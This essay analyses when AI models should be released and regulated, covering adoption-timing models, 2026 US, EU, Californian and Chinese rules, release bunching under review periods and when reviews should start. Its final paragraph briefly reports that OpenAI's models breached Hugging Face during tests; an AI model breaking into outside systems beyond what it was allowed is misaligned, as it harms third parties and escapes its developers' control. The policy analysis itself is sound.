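A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its power, while a short delay loses little compared with gains that will keep growing for decades. The opposite holds in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits. These dates apply to a whole technology in whole sectors, so a developer can't use them to decide how long to hold one model.

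Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that companies adopt the technology too early because they don't bear all of the damage. They propose a tax on its use, set separately for each sector and equal to the expected harm that a company ignores. If that is impractical, a government could bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a certain date. Fable 5's filter for risky requests was a loosely similar restriction.

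The case for patience depends on society learning about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only through use. For example, a laboratory test can catch a chatbot's wrong answers, but it can't easily show how millions of students will change their study habits.

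The next table applies Gans's approach to invented numbers. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Laboratory tests catch half of the harmful cases, and the chance that use reveals harm equals the share of people using AI. The last two columns give the best level of use in the first period.

| How people learn about harm | Can they stop using AI later? | 20% chance that AI is harmful | 27% chance that AI is harmful |
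|---|---|---|---|
| They don't learn | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |
| Only through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Only through use | No | 69% | 45% |

With a 27% chance of harm, AI isn't worth using on average. But if people can stop later and learn only through use, they should still adopt it fully, because harm in the first period would lead them to stop before the second. If they can't stop, partial use is best. Partial use resembles the staged release in the two-date example, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* likewise recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

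The disagreement is therefore about which harms tests can detect. Tests reveal many cyber and biological abilities, which is a reason to wait for results, but they miss most effects on education or employment, which is a reason for limited release.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, the regulator knows less than the company and isn't sure what the company wants. They prove that the best guarantee against a bad outcome is a cap, adjusted as evidence arrives, on how far the company can scale up the technology in each period. A company that stays below the cap does so because it might want to stop later. That caution also benefits society, so the regulator doesn't need to penalise the company for going slowly.

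A regulator could cap the number of users of a new AI release and raise the cap after each clean review. If a single malicious user could exploit an ability, the regulator would have to cap the ability itself instead. A user cap also spreads out gains that would arrive all at once after a fixed wait, which can be a benefit in itself. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) finds that gradual adoption is better than instant adoption when it saves more in adjustment costs than it gives up in technological gains.

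### The regulator's option to wait

Regulators also have to choose between acting now and acting later. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that a government should often wait to use its authority until it sees where problems arise, because a rule written too early may govern the wrong thing. Rinehart adds that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as powers to protect consumers and recall products.

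Rinehart also accepts that flexibility for the regulator creates uncertainty for companies. Several developers may therefore hold back their models until an expected rule arrives, then release them at about the same time.

The argument for waiting is strongest when a rule is hard to repeal and the harm is easy to undo. Suppose a rule costs society 10 a year, and the first year without it brings a 20% chance of a permanent loss of 100. If the government can repeal the rule after a year, acting now costs 10 and avoids an expected loss of 20. If the rule is permanent, it costs about 200 in today's money at a 5% interest rate, so the government should wait.

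Recent American rules on AI have been easy to undo, unlike the publication of a model. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and the next administration revoked it on January 20, 2025. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days.

Gans favors learning through use but also gives a reason to worry about waiting. By the time harms appear, developers may have taken one technical approach so far that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. The regulator would still have the legal right to act but few useful options.

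A regulator also has to learn something while it waits. For the most extreme risks, Rinehart considers detection more important than prevention. This view supports making developers report what they find more than it supports having no new rules. Much like the engineering study in Pindyck's example, reporting costs relatively little and leaves the larger decision open.

### The rules in December 2026

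Most current rules apply when a developer offers a model to outsiders:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it applies to | Does the developer need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force | Offering a model in the EU | No, but it must meet the duties |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Mainly public release | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Public release | No |
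| China's filing system | In force since August 2023 | Public release | Yes |
| US order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary | Release to partners | No |
| US restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ended June 30, 2026 | Any access by foreigners, including Anthropic's own staff | Yes |
| US request to limit GPT-5.6 | Ended by July 9, 2026 | Public release | No formal requirement |

None of these rules makes a developer wait before training a model. The EU decides which models pose a "systemic risk" by the size of the training run, with a default threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. But AI Futures Notes describes the resulting duties, including notification, evaluations, risk reduction and cybersecurity, as conditions for offering the model in the EU. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported that month.

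SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The report covers evaluations, assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law also requires periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't delay that use. The RAISE Act has the same requirements for public release, according to AI Futures Notes, so developers that already comply in California should have little reason to change their release dates in January.

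Requirements that apply to every release add to its fixed cost. Under the formula for saving up improvements, a 20% increase in the cost of a release lengthens the time between releases by about 10% and makes each jump about 10% larger. Reporting rules could therefore lead developers to bundle improvements into slightly fewer, larger releases, even without a waiting period. A developer may also launch first in countries without such rules.

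According to Qi, only China has a working system that requires approval before release. Providers of generative AI there must file their algorithms and pass a security assessment, and regulators had approved thousands of filings by October 2025. Qi expects quality lock-in to lower the quality of Chinese models but offers no data to test this. A fair test would compare each model on the day its developer submitted it with the same model on the day of release.

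#### The American restrictions of 2026

On June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the administration's policy as a rejection of "overly burdensome regulation". The order's voluntary framework allows up to 30 days for reviewing new models, down from 90 in a May draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

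The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. Mondaq notes that the order rules out a mandatory license but that developers may feel unable to refuse. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that by May every major American developer had already agreed to voluntary tests by a government center.

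The Commerce Department's export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed ten days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a license for access by any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, so it restricted internal use as well as customer access. An official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

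The department had long advised companies that giving foreigners remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown describes the new position as unprecedented, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* criticizes private, one-off orders for leaving the industry unable to tell what the threat is or which models will be next.

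Such orders make waiting more attractive, because a developer that can lose access to its market overnight has less to gain from an early launch and more reason to get the government's approval beforehand. But the developer can't learn what will satisfy the government if the criteria are secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the voluntary framework either, so only the participating companies would know its details.

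### Shared dates and bunched releases

Like the waits that developers choose for themselves, review periods don't bunch releases unless several of them end on a shared date.

Suppose regulators review models continuously but announce their decisions only on certain days. The five leading developers made 36 launches in the year to August 2026, and the public record rose by about 14 points a year. If all 36 models needed clearance and arrived at random times, the results would be:

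| Decisions announced | Launches per date | Average extra wait | Rise in the public record per date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.7 | 3.5 days | 0.3 points |
| Monthly | 3 | 15 days | 1.2 points |
| Quarterly | 9 | 46 days | 3.5 points |

Quarterly decisions would therefore create bursts even if developers never chose to wait. They would also create a rush before each cutoff, since a developer that missed one by a day would lose three months. Developers would submit some models with less testing than they had planned. The oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico similarly rushed to drill when their leases were about to expire.

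The start date of a new law also affects when developers release models. Developers with nearly finished models have a reason to launch before a strict rule takes effect, or to wait for a rule that limits their legal liability. A government can weaken both effects by phasing the rule in, for example by applying it only to models whose training starts after a certain date, since a developer can't easily change when it began training an existing model.

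The closest real case came in June 2026. On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The same day, another developer, evidently OpenAI with GPT-5.6, said it would first release its model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The department ended the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

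Two restricted models reached the public eight days apart, after the same administration had reviewed both. This fits the idea that clearance can cause releases to cluster. But it is a single episode, Fable 5 had already been public for three days in June, and OpenAI might have released its model in early July anyway.

A rolling review, which decides on each model as soon as its evaluation is finished, avoids most of this bunching. The regulator needs enough staff to keep up, because clearing a backlog in one week would recreate the burst. Staged access also spreads out public releases if different models move through the stages on different days. If officials widen access to every model at the same meeting, the releases still bunch together, but at a later stage.

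### When to start the review

The effect of a review on the internal-public gap depends on when the review starts. Suppose a developer uses a finished model internally for 60 days while preparing the launch, and a review takes 30 days.

| When the review happens | Internal use starts | Public release | Head start for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the launch preparations | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days |
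| Alongside internal use | Day 0 | Day 60 | 60 days |
| Before internal use | Day 30 | Day 90 | 60 days |

A review during internal use doesn't delay the public release. A review before internal use delays the developer's research as well as the launch, much like a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. It is the only one of the three that could slow development.

AI Futures Notes goes further, suggesting that if a model can do nearly all AI research by itself, companies should release it to the public before using it in their own research. The developer would then have no head start, and mistakes would come to light in less critical work. This follows from its wider case against delaying public release, but it conflicts with the case for giving defenders a head start, because a model good enough to do AI research is probably also good at finding software flaws.

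A compromise rule would tie outside access to the start of internal use. A developer would have to give a model to government testers and independent evaluators on the day its own researchers begin using it, and also to selected defenders if the model has dangerous cyber abilities. The public could get the model later, but some outsiders would already know what the most capable systems can do.

Any trigger tied to internal use needs a definition that companies can't easily evade. A developer could call months of useful work "testing", and regulators can't observe internal use as they can a public launch. Enforcement would require access to usage records or protection for employees who report violations. Even then, the trigger would come too late to prevent some accidents. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during tests, before anyone had decided to use them for work, so security rules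 have to apply from the start of training.
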